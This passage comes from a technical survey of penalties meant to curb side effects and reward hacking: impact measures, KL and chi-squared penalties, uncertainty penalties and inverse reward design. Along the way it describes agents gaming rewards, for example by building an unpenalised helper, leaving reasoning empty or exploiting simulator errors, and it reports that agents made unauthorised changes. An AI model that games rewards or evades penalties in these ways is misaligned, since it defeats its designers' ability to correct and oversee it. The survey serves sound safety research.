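1. It assembles the helper without legs. It could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it pays no penalty.
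2. It programs the helper to stay still for two turns and then pursue the robot's reward without restriction.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The delay keeps the helper from getting in the way, so the robot's own ability still hasn't changed.
4. It does nothing from then on. The stepwise penalty for doing nothing is always zero, whatever the helper does.

Rollouts in which the robot does nothing make this harder, because the robot really is doing nothing and so the helper cannot behave well in the simulation and differently in reality. Armstrong concludes that the penalty then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists.

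An inaction baseline constrains the helper only partly. Suppose the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The robot is penalized for taking this route, because getting closer to the red button increases its ability to press it. A helper that doesn't take orders from the robot can take the route without a penalty, because its position doesn't affect what the robot could do. The penalty still applies if the helper is about to press the red button itself, so it discourages the helper from pressing the button but not from gaining the power to press it.

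Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade with a helper. If the robot has to give the helper its own legs, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss, unless the helper obeys its orders. Armstrong therefore thinks helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve its options.

The robot doesn't need a helper. It could disable its own ability to turn while walking and then go straight past the red button. Its measured ability would not increase, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

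One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that the penalty can't distinguish a helper from a human. Removing the comparison with inaction would close the loophole but would also give the agent a reason to stop people from getting too good at the auxiliary goals. This commenter expected that robust penalties would require detailed knowledge of the environment. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that working out who is responsible for an effect is a distraction. Another commenter proposed using the previous state as the baseline. Armstrong answered that this would distort goals whose rewards vary over time and would not prevent the agent from building a helper.

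The SafeLife results support Turner's claim about scaling but don't answer the objection, because none of these experiments tested whether an agent would build a helper. Armstrong's argument, however, shows only that the loophole exists, not that training would find it. A gridworld agent probably wouldn't find it, but some language-model agents can start another agent with a single command.

### Tests on language-model agents

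Nobody appears to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that trains a language model with AUP or relative reachability in its reward. Side effects are common enough to make such an experiment worthwhile. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects, without penalising them, in 11 frontier models working on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. A reward based only on reaching the goal would not have penalised the changes in those successful runs. Ambiguous instructions carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks with clear instructions and a hidden trap.

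In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested an explicit side-effect penalty on language-model agents. They found that it made the unreviewed favours agents did for one another less harmful but only slightly less common.

The method most similar to AUP comes from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which applies a penalty when an agent chooses an action, not during training. Several smaller models, the overseers, score each possible action. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between these scores and the overseers' scores for a safe baseline action. The agent subtracts the penalty from its own rating of each action and takes the action with the highest result. The penalty is calculated as in AUP, but it measures differences in the overseers' scores instead of changes in what the agent is able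 to do, so the method doesn't test whether preserving options makes a language model safer.

The weight λ adjusts to meet a target rate of violations. After each action, λ changes by 0.1 × (loss − target), where the loss is 0 if the agent caused no avoidable violation. With a target of 10%, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01, so one violation in ten steps leaves λ unchanged.

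Overman and Bayati tested the method on a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game ten times, for 100 steps each, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
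| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without clearly reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. In a second experiment, on a coding agent instructed to insert security flaws, the method also kept failures close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

If the overseers give a harmful action nearly the same scores as the baseline, the penalty is close to zero and only a very large λ will stop the agent. Because the method also needs feedback about violations and controls their average rate, Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

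## The KL penalty against drift from the starting model

Overman and Bayati compare an agent's actions with a safe baseline while the agent is in use. RLHF makes a similar comparison during training, with the reference policy as the baseline. The penalty is a weight, β, times the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the reference policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy as of 2026. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), the idea came from control theory, and Jaques and colleagues applied it in 2019 to language models with rewards learned from human preferences.

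### The objective and its best policy

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a response, r is the proxy reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

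Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that π* is the best policy. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of π is π*. Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

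The weight β sets how strongly the reward changes the reference probabilities. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1.

As an invented example, suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 10% of the time and a mediocre one nearly 90% of the time. One time in a million, it produces a garbled string. The reward model scores these 2, 0 and 6, so it is badly wrong about the string. The best policy for each β is:

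| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Garbled string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 90% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.003% | 99% |

Reducing β helps at first, but below about 0.35 the garbled string becomes more likely than the good answer. The penalty delays overoptimisation without correcting the reward model's error.

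If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the penalty rules it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely assign zero probability to text, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. Developers can't list every response to calculate π*, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning. The policy samples a response and receives the response's score minus β × log(π/π_ref). Some developers keep β fixed, and others adjust it during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

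The penalty does little to stop training from amplifying faults that the reference policy already has. If the reference policy flatters the user in one response out of ten, a policy that always flatters has a KL divergence of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is about the same as for best-of-26 sampling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that the method depends on a reference policy that performs well enough, and studies settings that lack one. A response can also be likely under the reference policy but unlike the reward model's training data.

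### What the penalty did in the 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty raises the gold score that reinforcement learning reaches at a given KL divergence. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of β.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so it had the same effect on that score as stopping the training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

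They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the starting model even when β is zero. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) generalised from the result, arguing that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

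The experiments also showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, but its KL divergence was far larger at the same stage of optimisation. Without a penalty, that divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can drift a long way through changes in wording that don't affect its reward, while a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

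These results come from GPT-3-era models, but later work supports the shape of the gold-score curves in other settings. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), studied methods that train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of the gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

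Aouad and colleagues tested the best policy directly, without reinforcement learning. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and reweighted them by the exponential of the proxy score, following the formula for π*. The best achievable gold score grew with the number of comparisons the same way it did for best-of-n. This supports treating the two methods alike when deciding how much divergence to allow. But they leave human preferences and trained policies to future work, so their experiment doesn't settle whether a KL penalty is better than early stopping.

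They also proved that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). A divergence of 10 nats allows a gain of at most about 4.5 standard deviations, and 0.02 nats allows at most 0.2. The limit depends on how rare extreme rewards are.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no such limit exists if the proxy reward has heavy tails. They treat the proxy as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

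Suppose the reference policy has a probability of 10⁻¹² of producing an output that scores above 1,000,000. A new policy raises that probability to 0.001 and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs slightly to make room. The consequences are:

- **Proxy reward:** the average rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points.
- **KL divergence:** 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010, or about 0.02 nats.

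The new policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective unless β is above about 50,000. With a β that large, the reward would hardly affect ordinary answers, because scoring one point higher than another answer would raise an answer's relative odds by only 0.002%.

The policy can reduce the divergence further by making rarer outputs more likely. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is 1/t², which fits the numbers above. Outputs scoring above a billion then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the policy raises that to one in a million, the average again rises by about 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily large gain with an arbitrarily small divergence.

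As long as the true reward is light-tailed, its average barely changes when the KL divergence is near zero. In the example, 999 responses in 1,000 come from the same distribution as before. The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is that optimisation achieves nothing useful, although the rare extreme outputs could also be harmful in themselves.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A run that samples a million responses from the reference policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a particular output whose probability is 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could still allow real improvement.

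They are more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy could then raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme, and make room for this within the target by letting the quality of its other answers fall back towards the reference policy's. They expect this to bring little or no true gain, but they argue from a simple model and do not prove it.

### Light-tailed errors and real reward models

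The results are much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the average true reward under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average. The noise makes optimisation less effective but never causes the true reward to fall. In their experiments the true reward did fall, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to errors the reward model makes on text unlike its training data.

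Kwa and colleagues also suspect that error and true reward are not independent in practice, and they show how much this matters. In one example, the true reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The error is zero for responses with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and for those in between it is normal with standard deviation 2. The proxy is light-tailed and correct on average at every level of true reward. But responses with very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because only they have errors. However strictly one selects on the proxy, the average true reward stays at about 1 or less. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

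To find out which case applies to real reward models, the researchers examined two open ones, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random text and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

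Random sampling is unlikely to find outputs as rare as one in a trillion, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points, whereas the policy in the heavy-tailed example gained 1,000 points with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

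This is moderately reassuring about those two models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and newer reward models or other sources of reward could behave differently. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

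A designer can rule out unlimited gains by capping the reward. Capping does little harm if the reward is only a rough proxy, but it can distort a reward that is meant to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would then have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the penalty. Instead of comparing the policies' choices in each situation, they compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. This distribution is called the occupancy measure, μ. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

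χ² = average of (μ_π / μ_base − 1)

The average is over the states and actions of the trained policy, and the base policy is the reference policy. If the trained policy makes an action a million times as likely as the base policy does, the ratio inside χ² is a million, while the logarithm inside the KL divergence is only about 14.

Their main theorem gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy. Then

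gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, if r = 0.8, χ² = 4 and the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations, then the true reward rises by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16 instead, the guaranteed minimum is −0.5, so the true reward may fall. To raise the guaranteed minimum, the designer maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so a proxy with a higher r needs a smaller penalty.

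The heavy-tailed example shows why changing the divergence matters. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward, which has a variance of 1, except on a set of outputs with a total probability of 10⁻¹² that mistakenly score 1,000,000. These outputs add 10⁻¹² × (10⁶)² = 1 to the proxy's variance, so σ = √2, r = 1/√2 and λ = 1. Raising their total probability to 0.001 gives a χ² of about 1,000,000 and so a penalty of about 1,000, which cancels the whole gain in proxy reward.

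However, the calculation depends on knowing σ and r. A designer who estimated them from a million ordinary responses would almost certainly see none of the extreme outputs, so the proxy would look perfect and the formula would set λ to zero. For some heavy-tailed rewards, σ is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

Comparing states instead of actions matters when small differences accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy can stay close to the base policy in its actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps.

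Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, and use its output to estimate the ratio between them. They tested the method in five environments:

- **Traffic:** autonomous cars regulate traffic. The proxy is average speed, which the cars can raise by blocking motorway on-ramps.
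- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown rules. The proxy leaves out political costs.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin. The proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **RLHF:** a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a gridworld robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

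The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
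| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

All of the penalties prevented the collapse that training on the proxy alone caused. Comparing states as well as actions made the clearest further difference in the glucose task, where it achieved about 86% of the improvement possible with the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%. The advantage of χ² over KL was large in the tomato gridworld but small elsewhere. In RLHF it was 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with the KL penalty.

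Choosing the best weight for each penalty requires the true reward, which designers don't normally have. Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² penalties and penalties on states tended to work over a wider range of weights, so a designer who has to guess the weight may do better with them.

Results for the χ² penalty were less favourable when *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a different kind of task, reasoning about the positions of objects in images. On several subtasks, a χ² penalty with a weight of 0.01 did worse than both a KL penalty of the same weight and no penalty. But the comparison covers only one weight, and χ² grows so much faster than KL that equal weights do not make the two penalties equally strict.

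### Reasoning models since 2025

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training them, removes it because a model that learns to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. To avoid reward hacking, DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also sets β to zero and relies on limiting how far each update can change the policy. "A Comedy of Estimators" reports two other arguments for dropping the term, which are that it restricts exploration and uses extra memory.

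A reward between −1 and 1 rules out the unlimited gains in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but hacking is still possible, since a policy that passes the check without solving the problem earns the full reward.

Other developers keep the KL penalty, often for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on a model that handles images and text. Without it, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at first, but its reasoning gradually deteriorated as it forgot earlier knowledge. With the penalty, the model improved less on reasoning but consistently did better on general benchmarks. In SpatialThinker's experiment, removing the penalty noticeably reduced performance, especially on three-dimensional tasks.

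*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that have had no fine-tuning on example answers. The researchers found that, for a model that already reasons well, the penalty kept training stable and the model's outputs varied. But over a long run, the penalty came to dominate the objective and progress slowed, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained one. This removes the limit on total drift, because the measured divergence resets to zero with each replacement. If the policy has already learned a hack, the new reference policy includes it.

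*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's weight, β, by subject, and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics. It also corrects the estimate of the KL divergence, which has to be made from sampled text because training can't sum over all responses. The samples come from a slightly older version of the policy, which biases the usual estimate. DeepSeek reweights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. This removes the bias from the training signal and helps keep training stable.

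A very small β is sometimes enough to keep training stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL term and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The model still hacked its reward. It sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for length. Some responses then earned that reward by adding more empty sections.

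## Uncertainty penalties in learned simulators and unfamiliar terrain

A KL penalty discourages drift from the reference policy even where the proxy reward is accurate. An uncertainty penalty is meant to subtract reward only where an estimate used in training is likely to be wrong. This could be an estimate of an action's outcome or of how much the designers would value that outcome.

### Penalising a simulator's errors

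Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, which is useful in areas like driving and healthcare, where trial and error can be dangerous. One approach is to train a neural network on the recordings to predict the next state and the reward for each action. The policy then trains in this learned simulator instead of the real world. The simulator is least reliable in situations the recordings don't cover, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that a robot moves fastest by throwing itself forward, the policy will learn to do that.

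Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate of the simulator's error from the reward:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is the estimated error of the simulator's prediction, and λ is the penalty weight. They prove that if u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, the total penalised reward in the simulator is a lower bound on the total reward the policy would earn in reality. The proof has three steps:

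1. The two totals differ because the simulator predicts wrong next states. Each wrong prediction contributes γ times the difference in value between the predicted and the real next state. γ is the discount factor, and a state's value is the total reward the policy would really earn from there.
2. This difference is at most c × d, where d is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, c = r_max/(1 − γ), the largest total possible.
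3. If λ = γc and u is at least d, the penalty at each step is at least as large as the simulator's possible overstatement at that step.

Under a further theorem, the learned policy's total real reward is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times π's total estimated error. This error should be small for the policy that produced the recordings, because the simulator learned from that policy's behaviour. The learned policy should therefore do almost as well as that policy, or better.

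### What the guarantee needs

The weight λ in the theorem can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, c is 100 and λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 then subtracts 0.99 points from the reward at each step, nearly the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

Yu and colleagues estimate u with an ensemble of networks. Each network predicts a distribution of next states, and u is the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake and all predict a small standard deviation. Suppose every network predicts that a robot will stay upright, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in its height, but the robot drops by a metre. The error is then 50 times the estimate, and the bound no longer holds.

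The uncertainty estimate can also be too high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, with randomness in the environment. A penalty on this variance can discourage an action with a random outcome even if the simulator predicts the probabilities perfectly.

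The proof also assumes that the simulator and the real world have the same reward function. If that function is a faulty proxy, the bound applies to the proxy reward and does not guarantee anything about the true reward.

### Benchmark results

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings from three simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Of the six methods compared, MOPO had the highest average score on six of the sets. It also beat MBPO, a similar method without the penalty, on 11 of the 12.

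The exception was a set of recordings of a one-legged robot, the hopper, that included expert behaviour. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 for MBPO and 111.9 for a policy that imitated the recordings. If the data already contains good behaviour, imitation can work better than training in a simulator.

The penalty mattered most when the new task required unfamiliar behaviour. In one test, the recordings showed a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531 points with the penalty and 19 without it. On one of the standard sets of recordings, removing the penalty made no difference.

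Larger angles show how far the method could generalise:

| Angle | MOPO | Best recorded run | Average recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,531 | 2,312 | 867 |
| 45° | 2,571 | 3,169 | 1,106 |
| 60° | 841 | 1,954 | 847 |
| 90° | −503 | 839 | −902 |

At 30 degrees, MOPO outperformed every recorded run. At 60 degrees, it did no better than the average recorded run, and its results varied widely between training runs. The penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the simulator's mistakes, but it can't supply the missing data.

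### How well the estimates track real error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared several uncertainty estimates with the simulator's actual errors. They first tested the estimates on recordings of other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty, picked those whose simulated reward most exceeded their real reward, and replayed their actions in the real environment.

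For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between MOPO's estimate and the real error was 0.78 on the other recordings but only 0.58 for the exploiting policies. An alternative that also counts disagreement between the networks' predictions did slightly better, at 0.82 and 0.61. So an estimate can do well on ordinary data but be less reliable for the policies it is supposed to restrain. For the hopper, however, neither estimate got worse in the harder test.

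Lu and colleagues also found that the better uncertainty estimates follow the simulator's error more closely than they follow distance from the training data. These estimates can assign high certainty to situations far from that data. This is useful if the simulator is accurate there, but it means the penalty is not a general safeguard against unfamiliar situations.

Even a perfect estimate of the simulator's error might not be enough. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics, leaving no error to penalise. Methods of this type then failed completely on most of the environments tested, so simulator error can't be the only problem in this kind of training.

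Researchers have since used MOPO's approach for physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a learned simulator with a penalty for disagreement among its networks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested that penalty on recordings from a four-legged robot. Over 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, so disagreement was a good indicator of where the simulator was more likely to be wrong.

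The ensemble was much worse at estimating the size of its errors. If its spread matched its errors and these followed a normal distribution, 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. One reason is that the released program feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to all five networks at every step, so their separate mistakes don't build up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. The networks also share most of their internal processing, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

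The error grows faster than the spread over a simulated run, so the spread does not understate the error by a constant factor that a larger λ could correct. A λ that is right for early steps is too small for later ones. Singh studied one robot, one gait and one dataset and trained no policy, so we don't know how much this would affect a robot's behaviour.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) agrees that error outside the data usually correlates strongly with epistemic uncertainty, but criticises penalties that treat each step separately. It instead includes uncertainty about the simulator in the estimate of long-term reward.

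### Inverse reward design

MOPO assumes that the reward function is right and the simulator may be wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers the opposite problem. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only these kinds of terrain. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through.

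Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in the design setting)

The exponent contains the true reward that a robot earns by following the written reward, and β sets how competent we assume the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. On a map without lava, the value of lava doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, so Alice's choice leaves the robot as uncertain about that value as before.

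The robot then has to act on this uncertainty, and maximising the average reward is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step on dirt costs 0.1 points and that lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. A shortcut crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses nine squares of dirt:

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
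|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −10.4 | −0.4 | 9.6 | −0.4 | −10.4 |
| Detour | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Although the shortcut has the better average, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that the worst case can be taken for each state separately or for the whole route. In the original experiments, taking it separately at every step worked better, because no single sampled reward had to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

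The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot could identify each terrain type, including lava, it reliably avoided lava. It also avoided a form of reward hacking in which lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other. It went to the real target, where both sensors indicated the target.

In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still did well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. But when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier often misclassified at least one lava square as a target.

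The approach assumes that the robot knows which setting the designer had in mind and that the true reward is among the possibilities it considers. Both the original paper and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) use rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. The approach also assumes that the written reward works well in the design setting. If a policy can already hack the reward there, the method will treat the hack as evidence of what the designer wanted.

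### Learning when to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) get the uncertainty from examples of rewards instead of a written formula. In their first task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit, earning 1 point if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters. An ordinary learner, which relies on a single reward estimate, asked for help less than 2% of the time on clothes.

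The cautious agent trains an ensemble of reward models on the digits. It then repeatedly samples N of them, averages the k that give its current policy the lowest reward, and adjusts the policy to raise that average. In a simplified example, five models estimate the reward for answering "7" to a picture of a shoe as 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0. The average of all five is 0.32, which is above 0.25, so an agent that used them all would answer "7". With k = 2, the agent averages only the lowest two, gets 0, and asks for help.

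Without being told which action was safe, the agent behaved cautiously in all the tasks, including a driving gridworld where caution required planning several steps ahead. It became more cautious as the ratio k/N fell, so this ratio controls caution as a penalty weight would.

As in inverse reward design, the agent plans for unfavourable rewards, but it doesn't need a model of how a designer writes them. It relies on its reward models disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, so if every model mistakes a pair of glasses for an 8, the agent will confidently answer "8". The method also does not account for uncertainty about the outcomes of actions, which MOPO addresses.

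### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a measure of uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

score = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate from an ensemble of five value estimators, σ_m is their disagreement and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. With the default settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with μ = 4 and σ_m + σ_h = 1 therefore scores 2.

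The formula works as intended only when μ is positive. An action with a value of −4 and the same uncertainty scores −2, so uncertainty raises the score of a harmful action. Singha's proofs about the formula assume non-negative values. The convergence proof covers a different rule, which discounts only the immediate reward.

The main tests used gridworlds with a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave the agent 4 points per visit but counted against it under the true reward. Each step cost 0.1 points. An agent could return to a trap, so three visits already earned more than the goal. Singha reports a 93.7% fall in trap visits compared with ordinary learning, and tests of partial versions on the smallest grid suggest that both kinds of disagreement helped:

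| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Discount for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discount for ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Discount for both | 0 |

However, the design of the traps favours the method. One simulated annotator's labels had noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 everywhere else, while the other two annotators had the same noise everywhere. The annotators therefore disagreed most about the squares the agent was supposed to avoid, and the competing methods didn't use this signal. Real annotators may agree about a hack. If they all like flattering answers, for example, σ_h will be low and the filter will barely reduce the reward for flattery.

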